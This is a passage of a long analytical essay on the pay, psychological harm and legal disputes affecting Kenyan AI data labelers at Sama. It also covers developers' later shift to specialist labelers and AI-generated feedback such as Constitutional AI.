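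Wertheimer's own, more specific standard defines a fair price as what a competitive market would set if neither side took special advantage of the other's ignorance or need. The trial suggests that Sama paid at least the going rate for young people with similar backgrounds, so the wage itself probably meets this standard. Ignorance is a bigger problem, since some of the workers did not know at first who the client was. If they also didn't know how disturbing the passages would be, they had no way to judge whether $70 a month was enough.

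The nonworseness claim applies only if the workers consented and gained overall. A worker left with a lasting psychological injury may not have gained. If so, the claim does not defend that worker's pay, regardless of what a fair division of the $12.50 would have been.

### Contractors who called their pay fair

InstructGPT's survey of its contractors is hard to reconcile with the view that outsourcing to poorer countries is exploitative in itself. The contractors worked for the same developer as the Kenyan labelers, and many were Filipino or Bangladeshi, yet seventeen of the nineteen who responded called their pay fair.

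A critic can reply that the workers were mistaken. A contractor in Dhaka would naturally compare the pay with local salaries and had no way of knowing what the labels were worth to OpenAI. On Kates's view, a fair share doesn't depend on what the worker thinks is fair. But a critic who sets aside the workers' opinion needs other evidence, and the most important piece, the wage, is missing because OpenAI left it out of its paper.

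Defending the pay on the basis of workers' satisfaction also raises a problem, because under that standard a company could make almost any wage fair by recruiting where people expect the least.

The contractors' answers are still stronger evidence of fair treatment than anything the workers in Nairobi are known to have said. The contractors were asked about the pay itself, while Sama's employees said that they needed the work, which people can say of a badly paid job. The two groups' circumstances also differed in ways that matter to most accounts of exploitation. Contractors hired through Upwork could look for other clients on the same site, and only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model contained sensitive material. Sama's employees depended on one employer and worked entirely with disturbing text. These differences would be good reasons to judge the two groups' pay differently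 even if their wages were similar by local standards.

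## Psychological harm and who answers for it

Any benefit the Nairobi labelers got from the OpenAI project has to be weighed against the effects of months spent reading about rape, murder and child abuse. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had mentally scarred them. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic account of bestiality committed in front of a young child. "That was torture," he said. He read similar passages all week, and the image still disturbed him by Friday.

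Okinyi, the quality analyst, told The Guardian in 2023 that reading about rapists had made him avoid people and suspect those around him. His wife, who was pregnant, told him he had changed, and left him.

Perrigo's four sources made up between 8% and 11% of the project's workforce, depending on the estimate of its size. If their accounts are accurate, at least that share of workers felt damaged by the job. The true share could be much higher, since Perrigo did not survey the others, or close to that minimum, since people hurt by a job have more reason to talk to a journalist. The workers described symptoms, which are not a diagnosis. But they spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods, so they had little to gain from exaggerating.

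### The dispute over counseling

Sama provided "wellness" counselors for the labelers. All four workers said the sessions didn't help, and that they rarely attended because of pressure to be more productive. Two said they could only join group sessions. One said managers had repeatedly refused requests to see a counselor alone.

Sama said it was "incorrect" that employees had access only to group sessions. Its spokesperson said they were entitled to individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, and that the therapists were available at any time.

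Sama's account and the workers' can both be largely true, because employees may have been entitled to counseling that they struggled to use. A therapist may be free all day while a labeler with a hundred passages left to read can't spare an hour. Labelers also earned commission for speed, so attending a session could cost them money. But this doesn't explain the refused requests, which Sama didn't address when it described its policy in general terms. A log of who asked for individual sessions and who attended them would settle the matter.

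Giving workers time for counseling would have cost little. One hour a week is 2.2% of five nine-hour shifts and, at the hourly rate OpenAI paid Sama, would have cost $12.50 per worker, plus the therapist's fee.

OpenAI told Perrigo that its "previous understanding" was that Sama offered wellness programs and one-to-one counseling, let workers refuse any task without penalty, limited their exposure to explicit content, and gave sensitive material only to people trained for it. OpenAI did not say whether this understanding came from a contract, Sama's assurances or an assumption. The limit on exposure is particularly hard to reconcile with how Sama organized the work, since each of the three teams worked on sexual abuse, hate speech or violence. Even at Sama's own figure of 70 passages a shift, a labeler would have read about 350 a week.

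### Medical evidence from Facebook moderators

The available medical claims concern another group of Sama employees, who reviewed posts and videos for Facebook. Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000 Kenyan* (2026) reports that a 2024 civil lawsuit alleged severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), depression and anxiety among 140 of these moderators. People with PTSD relive a terrible event in memories or nightmares, avoid reminders of it, and often become irritable or constantly alert. Doctors diagnose it only if the symptoms last more than a month.

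The 140 cases are hard to convert into a rate. About 200 people lost their jobs when Sama stopped moderating for Facebook in 2023. If all 140 came from that group, 70% of it was severely ill. But Sama had done the work since 2019, and many other moderators may have left before the layoffs. Even if a thousand people had held the job, 140 would be 14% of them, far more than the few percent of a general population who have PTSD at any one time.

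The number is still one side's claim in a lawsuit, and people who feel injured are more likely to sue. It also doesn't establish the cause, since Sama recruited moderators from several African countries and some may have arrived with earlier trauma. To isolate the effect of the work, doctors would need to examine people with similar histories who had done a different job.

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, sued Meta and Sama in 2022. According to Global Voices' *Lawsuit against Meta in Kenya paves the way for African countries* (2023), he and 12 other former employees attributed their psychological injuries to both repeated exposure to violent content and a "toxic working environment". If the environment contributed to the injuries, their evidence about it is relevant to the OpenAI project, because Sama managed both workforces.

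### What carries over from video to text

The Facebook moderators and the OpenAI labelers both had to look at disturbing material for most of the day, could not predict what would come next, and could do nothing for anyone they saw or read about. Moderators told the Associated Press that they spent eight hours a day watching horrific content and that Sama did little to provide counseling, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. The OpenAI labelers made a very similar complaint about counseling to Perrigo.

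Video moderators see real people's injuries and hear their voices, and they may recognize someone. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a moderator who began to see friends' faces in the shadows a few weeks into the job. Text labelers have to imagine the scene, which may make it less vivid. But they also have to understand a passage to classify it, whereas a moderator can sometimes identify a forbidden video from a few muted seconds. Without a study that compares the two jobs, there is no good basis for applying the moderators' rate of illness to the labelers.

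Under DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, people can be diagnosed with PTSD if their jobs repeatedly expose them to disturbing details of traumatic events, as happens to police officers who handle child abuse cases. Exposure through electronic media counts only if it is part of the person's work. A labeler who read hundreds of accounts of real abuse could therefore qualify.

Fiction is a harder case because the manual refers to actual or threatened death, injury or sexual violence, and some of the OpenAI passages were erotic stories or text written by a language model. A doctor might conclude that an invented rape doesn't count, however ill the reader is, and diagnose depression or anxiety instead. But the labelers often couldn't tell which passages were invented, and a person who believes that a child really suffered may react the same way even if the child doesn't exist.

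Anthropic's small wellbeing survey offers some evidence about the effects of text alone. The reviewers surveyed reported little distress after reading harmful conversations, but they could skip any conversation and had no quota. Their answers make it less likely that reading such text is always damaging, but provide little evidence about how it affects people who read it full-time for months with a target to meet.

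### Consent, care and shared responsibility

Informed consent means agreeing to something after learning what it involves and what the risks are, with a real chance to refuse and to stop later. A worker who knows only that a project contains "explicit content" has not learned much, because the phrase covers both an ordinary erotic story and a detailed description of child abuse. It also leaves out the amount of material, and reading several thousand passages poses a different risk from reading one.

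OpenAI's researchers had reviewed the texts and written the categories, so they could describe the material well. Sama was responsible for passing that description on to workers before assigning them. Okinyi and other former labelers told The Guardian that nobody had adequately warned them. If so, their agreement at the start was not fully informed, although they knew the material well by the time some of them asked to keep the work.

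The bonus for explicit material can make it harder for workers to use their right to stop. Suppose an agent could move to a milder project at any time but would lose the bonus. Someone already short of money might stay to keep it while their mental health steadily worsened. Sama could still reasonably say that losing the bonus was no penalty, since the agent no longer had to read the material. A developer that wanted workers to leave early enough could keep paying the bonus for another month or two after they moved.

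A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm that one can foresee. Sama plainly owed this duty as the employer, and it foresaw the harm, because it paid extra for the material and provided counselors. OpenAI foresaw it as well, or it would have had no reason to expect opt-outs and limits on exposure. What counts as reasonable then depends on what each company controlled:

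| Decision | OpenAI | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Which passages to label, and into which categories | Decided | Could object or withdraw |
| Number of passages per shift | Says it set no targets | Set targets and paid commission for meeting them |
| Counseling and breaks | Left to Sama; could have checked | Decided |
| Price of the work | Agreed to $12.50 an hour | Agreed to $12.50 an hour and set wages |

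The workers controlled very little. They could work more slowly, ask for counseling or leave, and each of these choices could cost them money.

Joint responsibility means that two or more parties answer for the same harm, whether or not they are equally at fault. The strongest legal version is joint and several liability, which lets an injured person collect the full compensation from any responsible party. The parties then settle their shares among themselves. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. If a court awarded a worker $20,000 and held the client 40% responsible, the client would owe $8,000 under several liability but might have to pay the whole $20,000 under joint and several liability.

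### Is a client responsible if it only sets the task?

OpenAI said in its defense that Sama managed the workers' mental health care. There is a good argument for dividing responsibility this way, because Sama's managers saw the labelers every day and OpenAI's researchers did not. A company that hires an accounting firm doesn't have to ask about the accountants' working conditions, and inspecting every supplier would be impractical for clients. Part of the fee also covered employee benefits, so OpenAI had already paid for some of the care it says it expected.

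The comparison with accountants fails because accounts don't normally injure the people who read them. In toxicity labeling, the passages are the hazard, so a client that chooses them sets the most important working condition. A better comparison is a factory that sends a toxic chemical to a contractor for processing. The contractor must supply masks and make sure workers wear them, but the factory must describe the chemical accurately and choose a contractor that can handle it safely. The factory would also be partly at fault if it had good reason to think that nobody wore a mask.

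By this standard, OpenAI had a duty to warn, to choose its supplier carefully and to check. It could have asked Sama for counseling attendance figures without inspecting the office. It could also communicate directly with the labelers, who sent its researchers questions about difficult passages. Anthropic's researchers, who worked with harmful text in the same period, asked outside experts about safeguards before designing their tasks, so such precautions were practical for a developer.

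The defense is stronger for harms that came from Sama's own decisions. If a manager refused a worker an individual counseling session to keep up the pace of labeling, and OpenAI neither knew nor had set a target, Sama deserves most of the blame. OpenAI would share it only to the extent that a reasonable check would have uncovered the refusals. A client is therefore responsible for more than the task itself in this kind of work, but it bears less of the blame for some of the injuries.

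Moderators' lawyers in Kenya have made a similar argument against Meta. They cited a 2005 decision, *C.P.C Industrial Products v Kosgei*, for the principle that a company which assigns and supervises outsourced work can't escape liability when the work harms someone. It would be difficult to show that OpenAI supervised the work, because its researchers defined the categories but Sama's team leaders and quality analysts oversaw the daily work.

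### The petition to parliament

In July 2023, Okinyi, Mathenge, Kairu and others petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate the conditions under which Sama's employees had worked for OpenAI, and to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work. Such a petition can lead to an inquiry or a new law, but it can't award damages.

More than three years later, in November 2026, the Oversight Lab, a human rights organization that works on technology in Africa, made similar demands. It called for compensation for data workers, investigations into the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). The petition had evidently not produced the protections its supporters wanted.

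Workers have had more success in organizing. In May 2023, more than 150 moderators who had worked on content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed Africa's first union of content moderators, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a later court ruling gave outsourced workers in Kenya the right to join unions and benefit from their workplace's collective agreements. That could matter a good deal for labelers, because a union can bargain for counseling time before anyone becomes ill, whereas a lawsuit comes afterward.

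### Can Meta be sued in Kenya?

The main Kenyan lawsuits concern Facebook moderators and name Meta, not OpenAI, as the client. They are still the best guide to how Kenyan courts treat a foreign technology company that outsources work to a local firm.

Motaung sued Meta and Sama in May 2022 on behalf of himself and other moderators. In March 2023, a second group sued after Sama announced that it would end its moderation work and make them redundant. They called the redundancies a sham. According to Nairobi Law Monthly, they also accused Majorel, the firm that took over the contract, of blacklisting them on Meta's instructions. More than 180 people eventually joined the second case.

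Meta asked the labor court to remove it from both cases. It argued that it was a foreign company with no presence in Kenya, that the Kenyan constitution did not apply to it, and that Sama had employed the moderators. Sama agreed that it was the employer. The moderators replied that Meta earned money from Kenyan users, paid the country's digital service tax and had brought people to Nairobi to work for it.

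The labor court kept Meta in both cases. On June 2, 2023, Justice Byram Ongaya ruled that two Meta companies were the moderators' "primary employers", as the Kenyan newspaper Nation reported. He ordered Meta to suspend the redundancies until the case ended. Foxglove, a British nonprofit that supports the moderators, said in *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) that the decision made Facebook legally responsible for these workers and was probably the first of its kind in the world.

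That description was too strong for an interim ruling, and the workers said they went unpaid while the order was in force. Settlement talks collapsed in October 2023. In December, another judge found that Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" disobeyed an order to pay their wages, according to DW's *Kenya: Facebook parent Meta not in contempt*, but the order still required Meta to pay.

The Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's two appeals on September 20, 2024, in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), published by Kenya Law. The judges held that a court should strike out a case at an early stage only if it is hopeless. They found that three questions of fact required a full hearing with evidence: whether Meta does business in Kenya through the internet, whether the alleged violations happened there and whether Meta employed the moderators. Meta therefore had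 to defend itself, but the judges did not find that it had employed or harmed anyone. They also did not rule on the principle about supervision that the moderators' lawyers had cited.

A developer in OpenAI's position could expect the same treatment at the start of a case, since its lawyers would raise the same factual questions. It might do better at the full hearing, because Meta had many Kenyan users while the moderators worked, but ChatGPT came out eight months after Sama delivered its last labels to OpenAI. The labelers would have to rely more on the contract with Sama and on the fact that the harm took place in Nairobi.

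### The cases and the politics in late 2026

The labor court was due to rule in both moderator cases on February 12, 2026, but postponed its decisions. By then, the allegations included human trafficking, union busting and privacy violations as well as unfair dismissal and poor conditions, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry* (2026). On April 27, Ground News' *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* (2026) carried a report that the court had ruled in favor of 187 former moderators.

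The ruling did not end the dispute over Meta's responsibility. In mid-November, Ngugi still described the legal fight as a test of whether the company could avoid responsibility for the welfare of people it had never formally employed. Muthoni reported in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that another 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings from Meta and Sama. That is 120 million shillings each, or about 167 years of pay at the 60,000 shillings a month that moderators in the earlier case said they had earned, so the sum is clearly meant to cover much more than lost wages.

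Kenya's government has reasons to prefer weaker claims against foreign clients. Gathimba (2026), writing about a separate case over hateful posts during the Tigray war, argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the government has in effect taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026), in *Inside Kenya’s Hidden Deals with Big Tech*, report that after Motaung sued, Meta's outsourcing contractor raised its problem with the president.

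The government's concern about jobs has some basis. SCL's legal commentary *Below the Filter* predicted that technology companies might respond to the Kenyan rulings by looking for countries with more favorable laws. But a law that protected clients from such claims would leave injured workers with only the outsourcing firm to sue, and they would recover little if the firm had no money.

### 1,108 redundancies and a liquidation

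In April 2026, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended a contract. Meta had paused the work a month earlier, after allegations that Sama's workers had to watch private footage from Meta's smart glasses, including people in bathrooms and having sex. According to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), Sama said it had tried and failed to keep the work and was issuing redundancy notices under Section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act.

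That section requires at least a month's notice, or a month's pay instead, and severance pay of at least 15 days' wages for each year of service. Shopifreaks reported that the workers had six days' notice. Both accounts can be correct if Sama ended the work after six days and paid people for the rest of the month. According to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*, Sama also promised counseling and help finding other work. The company said it would continue data annotation and model evaluation.

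Sama carried on for about seven months. On November 9, Perrigo reported that Sama had written to its creditors that it was winding down and liquidating its assets, citing lawsuits as a reason. The lawsuits were no doubt expensive, and the ruling in April made them more threatening. But Sama had also just lost a contract that employed more than a thousand people, and a healthy company might have survived the legal costs. Blaming the lawsuits alone would make injured workers look responsible for their former colleagues losing their jobs.

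### What liquidation means for people with claims

When a company goes into liquidation, a liquidator sells what it owns and divides the proceeds among its creditors. The costs of the process and lenders with security over particular assets usually come first, followed by some employee claims, such as recent unpaid wages up to a limit. Compensation for an injury is normally an unsecured claim, which shares whatever remains with all the other unsecured claims:

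$$\text{payment} = c \times \frac{A - P}{U}$$

Here *c* is the worker's claim, *A* is the money the liquidator raises, *P* is the amount that others receive first, and *U* is the total of all unsecured claims. Suppose *A* is $5 million, *P* is $4 million, all of it owed to creditors with priority, and *U* is $20 million. Each unsecured creditor receives 5 cents on the dollar, so a worker with an award of $20,000 gets $1,000. If *P* is larger than *A*, the worker gets nothing.

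Workers whose cases are still in court also have claims of unknown value, so a liquidator may have to estimate the amount, dispute it or wait for a judgment. Insolvency can be slow even without this complication. allAfrica's *Kenya: Banda Homes Creditors Set for Fresh Meeting* (2026) describes a Kenyan property firm's insolvency case, filed in 2021. The liquidator was still arranging a creditors' meeting for November 2026, and the notice gave no estimate of what creditors would recover.

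Which company is liquidating also matters, because a parent and its subsidiary are legally separate, and people with a claim against one can't normally collect from the other. Sama has its headquarters in San Francisco, but the moderators sued a Kenyan company, Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited.

The liquidation makes joint responsibility much more valuable to the moderators than it was when Sama could pay. In the example above, a worker awarded $20,000 against Sama alone would recover $1,000. If Meta owed a separate 40% share, the worker would receive $8,000 from Meta and $600 from Sama (5% of the remaining $12,000), or $8,600 in total. If the two companies were jointly and severally liable, Meta could have to pay everything that Sama did not.

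The OpenAI labelers are in a weaker position than the moderators. Kenya's Employment Act generally gives workers three years to bring a claim, and the OpenAI project ended in March 2022. A constitutional petition like Motaung's has no fixed deadline, though a court may reject one filed late without good reason. The labelers' former employer is in liquidation, so OpenAI is the only company that could realistically pay them substantial compensation.

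## Why developers turned to specialists

In March 2026, four years after Sama delivered its last labels to OpenAI, Business Insider reported that OpenAI was training ChatGPT with freelancers who knew about farming, commercial flying, music composition and many other jobs. These freelancers are specialists, labelers whom a developer or its supplier hires for their training or experience in a field. They worked through Handshake AI, a San Francisco company that began as a job platform for young professionals. beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT on everything* quotes the report at length. One contractor said the project, called Stagecraft by Handshake, paid at least $50 an hour and had employed 3,000 to 4,000 people. Fifty dollars is four times what OpenAI paid Sama for an hour of labeling and at least 25 times what the labelers in Nairobi took home.

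### What specialists do and earn

Stagecraft contractors write realistic assignments from their own line of work. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026), each contractor invents a persona, decides what that person has to deliver, and writes prompts that person might type. Handshake reviews every submission twice, and OpenAI reviews it again before using it. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were each judged by only one person.

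Other suppliers advertise similar work. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP news report, describes openings at Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI. Handshake's *Agents and Business Managers of Artists, Performers, and Athletes* (2025) is a job listing for people who manage celebrities. AI Productivity, a less established outlet, gives rates at Mercor, another large supplier.

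| Date | Supplier | Work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Outlier | Biology, Malay, coding in Spanish | $30 to $50 |
| December 2025 | Handshake | Managing artists and athletes | $75 |
| March 2026 | Handshake, for OpenAI | Tasks from many occupations | $50 or more |
| 2025–26 | Mercor | Dermatology | Up to $250 |
| 2025–26 | Mercor | Poetry | $150 |
| 2025–26 | Mercor | Video captions | $45 |

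The highest rates are a poor guide to typical earnings. According to AI Productivity, Mercor pays more than $1.5 million a day to over 30,000 active contractors. That averages about $50 each, so most of them must work very short days or earn much less per hour than a dermatologist.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, changed its workforce abruptly. In September 2025 it dismissed about 500 of its 1,500 annotators, as NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok* reported. The email to staff, which appears in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, told them that "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions". The company announced on X that specialists were "adding huge value" and that it would increase their number tenfold. The expansion didn't last, at least according to Miller (2026), in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for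 Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, who reported the following June that xAI had stopped hiring them for Grok.

Anthropic had begun looking for better labelers earlier. In an undated case study, Surge AI writes that Anthropic tried several crowdwork and labeling platforms, found them lacking in quality and knowledge of language models, and moved to Surge, which offered labelers with expertise in law, medicine and science. The case study is an advertisement for Surge, and although it includes an endorsement from Anthropic cofounder Jared Kaplan, he praised the quality of the feedback and didn't mention specialists.

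### Quality, scandal or substitution

Developers may have turned to specialists because, as their models improved, lay labelers no longer had the expertise to train them further. Ouyang and colleagues had already told InstructGPT's labelers to skip tasks that needed expertise they didn't have. Skipping prevents some bad labels, but a model learns nothing from a question that everyone skips, so a developer who wants it to improve at tax law eventually has to find someone who can answer tax questions.

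The economics also change as questions get harder. Suppose a difficult comparison takes an hour, has one right answer, and labelers make independent mistakes. Lay labelers earn $15 an hour, the median in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of American data workers by a union of Google workers and an advocacy group. The developer wants the majority's choice to be right at least 90% of the time:

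| Chance that one lay labeler is right | Lay labelers needed | Cost per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 3 | $45 |
| 70% | 9 | $135 |
| 60% | 41 | $615 |
| 50% | No number is enough | |

A specialist who charges $75 and is right 90% of the time costs more than the crowd in the first row and much less than the crowd in the second. InstructGPT's labelers would fall in the first row, assuming every comparison they made had a right answer. If this account is correct, developers should have hired specialists first in subjects where lay people can't check an answer, and the specialists' labels should be measurably better there.

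A different explanation is that developers wanted to avoid scandal. After the reports from Nairobi, a developer that bought labels at $2 an hour risked bad publicity and lawsuits. If this was the main reason for the change, low-paid labeling should have shrunk after 2023, starting with toxic text, and pay should have risen for ordinary labelers too.

The third possibility is substitution, in which AI models take over the simple judgments and leave people the hard ones. If this is the explanation, generalist work should disappear fastest where a short written rule is enough to decide which answer is better, even where the pay was good and nobody had complained. We would also expect developers to cite cost, speed or consistency as their reasons.

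xAI's layoffs fit both the quality and the substitution accounts. They are harder to explain by scandal, since a company worried about its treatment of labelers would hardly dismiss 500 of them by email and cut off their access to its systems the same day.

### How Constitutional AI replaced harmlessness labels

Anthropic provided the clearest case of substituting a model for human labelers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels identifying harmful answers. They wrote a "constitution" of about ten principles and had a model apply them.

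The researchers began with an assistant trained only to be helpful, and gave it prompts crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. They then told the model to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and to rewrite it. The new version called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The model could repeat this several times, each time with a principle drawn at random. The researchers then trained a language model to imitate the final versions, which replaced human demonstrations.

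In the next stage, the retrained assistant wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A model received both as a multiple-choice question and picked the better one according to a principle. The researchers mixed these AI comparisons about harm with crowdworkers' comparisons about helpfulness, trained a single reward model on both, and continued with reinforcement learning as usual.

About 27% of the comparisons in Anthropic's earlier project were for harmlessness, so replacing them all still left most of the labeling to people. Crowdworkers also judged the finished assistants.

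Those judges preferred the new assistant to ones trained on human harmlessness labels. Their instructions gave it some advantage, because they had to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and the method aimed to produce an assistant that explains its objections. Still, the result shows that human harm labels were replaceable, at least for this purpose. The researchers also wrote 438 comparisons to test whether models could pick the better answer. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would soon match reward models trained on human feedback.

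Bai and colleagues gave four reasons for developing the method: to use AI to help supervise other AI, to stop evasive answers, to make the rules public and understandable, and to avoid collecting new labels whenever the rules changed. They traced the evasiveness to crowdworkers who had rewarded it, a complaint about quality. They did not list sparing workers from harmful text as a reason. The paper also appeared before TIME's investigation of the OpenAI project, although TIME had already written about Sama's work for Facebook.

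Replacing human labelers with AI did not work everywhere at the time. When OpenAI's researchers trained their toxicity classifier on machine-written text that no human had labeled, it got worse. Constitutional AI also left open whose values the assistant learned. Hundreds of crowdworkers had previously judged what was harmful, each with little influence, but now Anthropic's researchers chose the principles themselves. They admitted that they had done so in a "fairly ad hoc" way and thought a larger group should rewrite the principles.

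### Do experts prefer different answers?

If lay labels had become inadequate, experts should choose different answers than crowdworkers do. MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), allows a direct comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs of answers, and that the experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field.

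In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The two groups disagreed on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2% (about 265 pairs), and in the remaining disagreements one group called a tie. The groups disagreed about as often when a strong model faced a weak one as when the models were closely matched.

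That is a real difference, but it doesn't show that the experts were right, because the dataset has no answer key. A second comparison also makes expertise a less certain explanation. Jha compared the benchmark authors' verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, with those of experts they had recruited. Neither group was an ordinary crowd, yet they chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items. Any two groups with different instructions or habits might disagree about that often.

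The experts didn't agree much with each other either. The two experts assigned to a MultiPref pair gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time. About 26% of verdicts are ties, so two people choosing at random in the same proportions would agree on roughly 35% of pairs. The experts' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore about 0.23, slightly lower than the 0.26 for Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers.

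Jha gives no matching figure for MultiPref's crowdworkers, but the other figures allow an estimate. The experts were unanimous on 49.9% of all pairs, and on 27.6% of all pairs the crowdworkers were unanimous too. If agreement in one group were independent of agreement in the other, the crowdworkers would have been unanimous on about 55%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because pairs that are easy for one group tend to be easy for the other. The experts therefore seem to have been about as divided as the crowd.

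When Jha used the labels to rank six models, experts and crowdworkers produced the same order. Individual disagreements partly cancel out in an average, and most of the six models were far enough apart that small shifts didn't matter. Switching groups changed a model's win rate by about two percentage points. With ten models spread over the same range, Jha estimated an 86% chance that at least one would change places. A developer who only needs to pick the better of two very different models can therefore hire either group. Reward models learn from individual comparisons, so they may be more sensitive to who labels the data, though Jha did not train any to test this.

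Jha also had three AI models judge a sample of the pairs. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. If that holds more widely, a developer who replaces lay labelers with an AI judge gets judgments closer to the crowd's than to an expert's, and still needs experts where the two differ. But the effect is small, and the judges were unreliable. They reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when the two answers were shown in the opposite order.

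### When expertise improves a label

The best argument for specialists is that reward models have caught up with non-experts. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, a 2025 paper on how researchers evaluate language models, found that existing reward models and automatic measures often outperform non-expert raters, so only the highest-quality labels can improve them further. This also connects the quality account to substitution, because once a model judges answers better than a lay labeler does, the lay labels are both worse and more expensive than the model's.

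In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), experts agreed with one another on 87% of comparisons between responses to counseling clients. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study barely agreed, but they had to score each response instead of choosing between two, and their priorities differed. An expert's label is likely to be worth its price when a question has an answer that takes training to find, but training helps much less when experts have different priorities.

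Hiring experts doesn't guarantee that their expertise reaches the model. A biologist with a doctorate told researchers from AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a company had recruited people for particular areas of biology but, except for one task, gave them the same work as everyone else. Another worker, a business expert, said that a reviewer without that background had marked down their answer, and that managers advised them to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of appealing.

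Google moved in the opposite direction in late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. It had encouraged the people who rated its Gemini model's answers to skip tasks if they lacked the "critical expertise" for them, much as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT's labelers. Google then began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood instead. A rater who knows no chemistry may therefore approve a clear answer that is wrong. If quality were the only consideration, Google would have sent more of these tasks to specialists.

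### Low-paid labeling in 2025 and 2026

Low-paid labeling continued. Remotasks, another Scale AI subsidiary, paid about one US cent for tasks that could take hours, according to Dawn. In Medellín, Oskarina Fuentes worked for five platforms for 5 to 25 cents a task.

In June 2026, WageIndicator and the Data Labelers Association, a workers' group, published a survey of workers in Kenya. Men had earned an average of about 26,100 shillings (roughly $200) from their main employer or platform in the previous month, and women about 21,800. Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men, and no women, earned enough to cover living and working costs by WageIndicator's estimate. Some men reported 229 paid hours in a month. Only 57 people responded, all of them volunteers, and they may have been more worried than usual because the survey took place during the layoffs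 at Sama.

In August 2025, Sama raised its lowest salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month, according to Fairwork's assessment that year. This was 47% more than the 21,000 shillings that labelers on the OpenAI project had started on about four years earlier, before adjusting for inflation. In dollars, though, the new minimum was almost exactly what those labelers had earned with their bonus for explicit material. Sama said it had calculated a living wage by a recognized method, but Fairwork found that the calculation left out the cost of feeding dependents.

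The material has not become milder either. Ephantus Kanyugi, the association's vice-president, told AFP about outlining wounds in photographs of corpses and said nobody offered mental health support. For *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who had labeled pornography for eight hours a day and then worked a second job posing as a sex chatbot. Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder.

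Kanyugi, Asia and their colleagues are trying to change this through the Data Labelers Association. Ten workers formed a collective at the end of 2023 and wanted to start a trade union, but found that difficult in Kenya, according to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. They founded the association in early 2025 instead. It gained 339 members in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, and had 1,100 by June 2026. Most keep their membership secret because they fear losing work.

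The association wants better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to strict nondisclosure agreements. In October 2025 it was preparing a code of conduct for the large labeling platforms. Its president, Joan Kinyua, said in the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that labelers who went unpaid for a month's work had nobody to report it to. She also said that discussions of platform work were usually about drivers and couriers and left out labelers.

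Poor pay also persists in the United States. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in 2025, and a quarter of them relied on public assistance. Working the median 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour comes to $22,620 a year. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. The two groups recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to take part.

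Specialist suppliers also use low-paid generalists. Futurism reports that Mercor suddenly dismissed thousands of labelers and rehired them for a similar project at lower pay. AI Productivity reports that pay fell from $21 to $16 an hour for work on a Meta project that had employed about 5,000 people.

This evidence counts heavily against scandal as the main reason for the turn to specialists. If bad publicity had made low-paid labeling too damaging to continue, developers and their suppliers should have raised the lowest wages, but they mostly added better-paid jobs instead. OpenAI didn't leave Nairobi in response to criticism either, since Sama ended the contracts. Publicity could still affect particular deals, such as Meta's last contract with Sama, but there is no sign that Meta hired specialists to replace the Sama employees who lost their jobs.

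### What developers now promise

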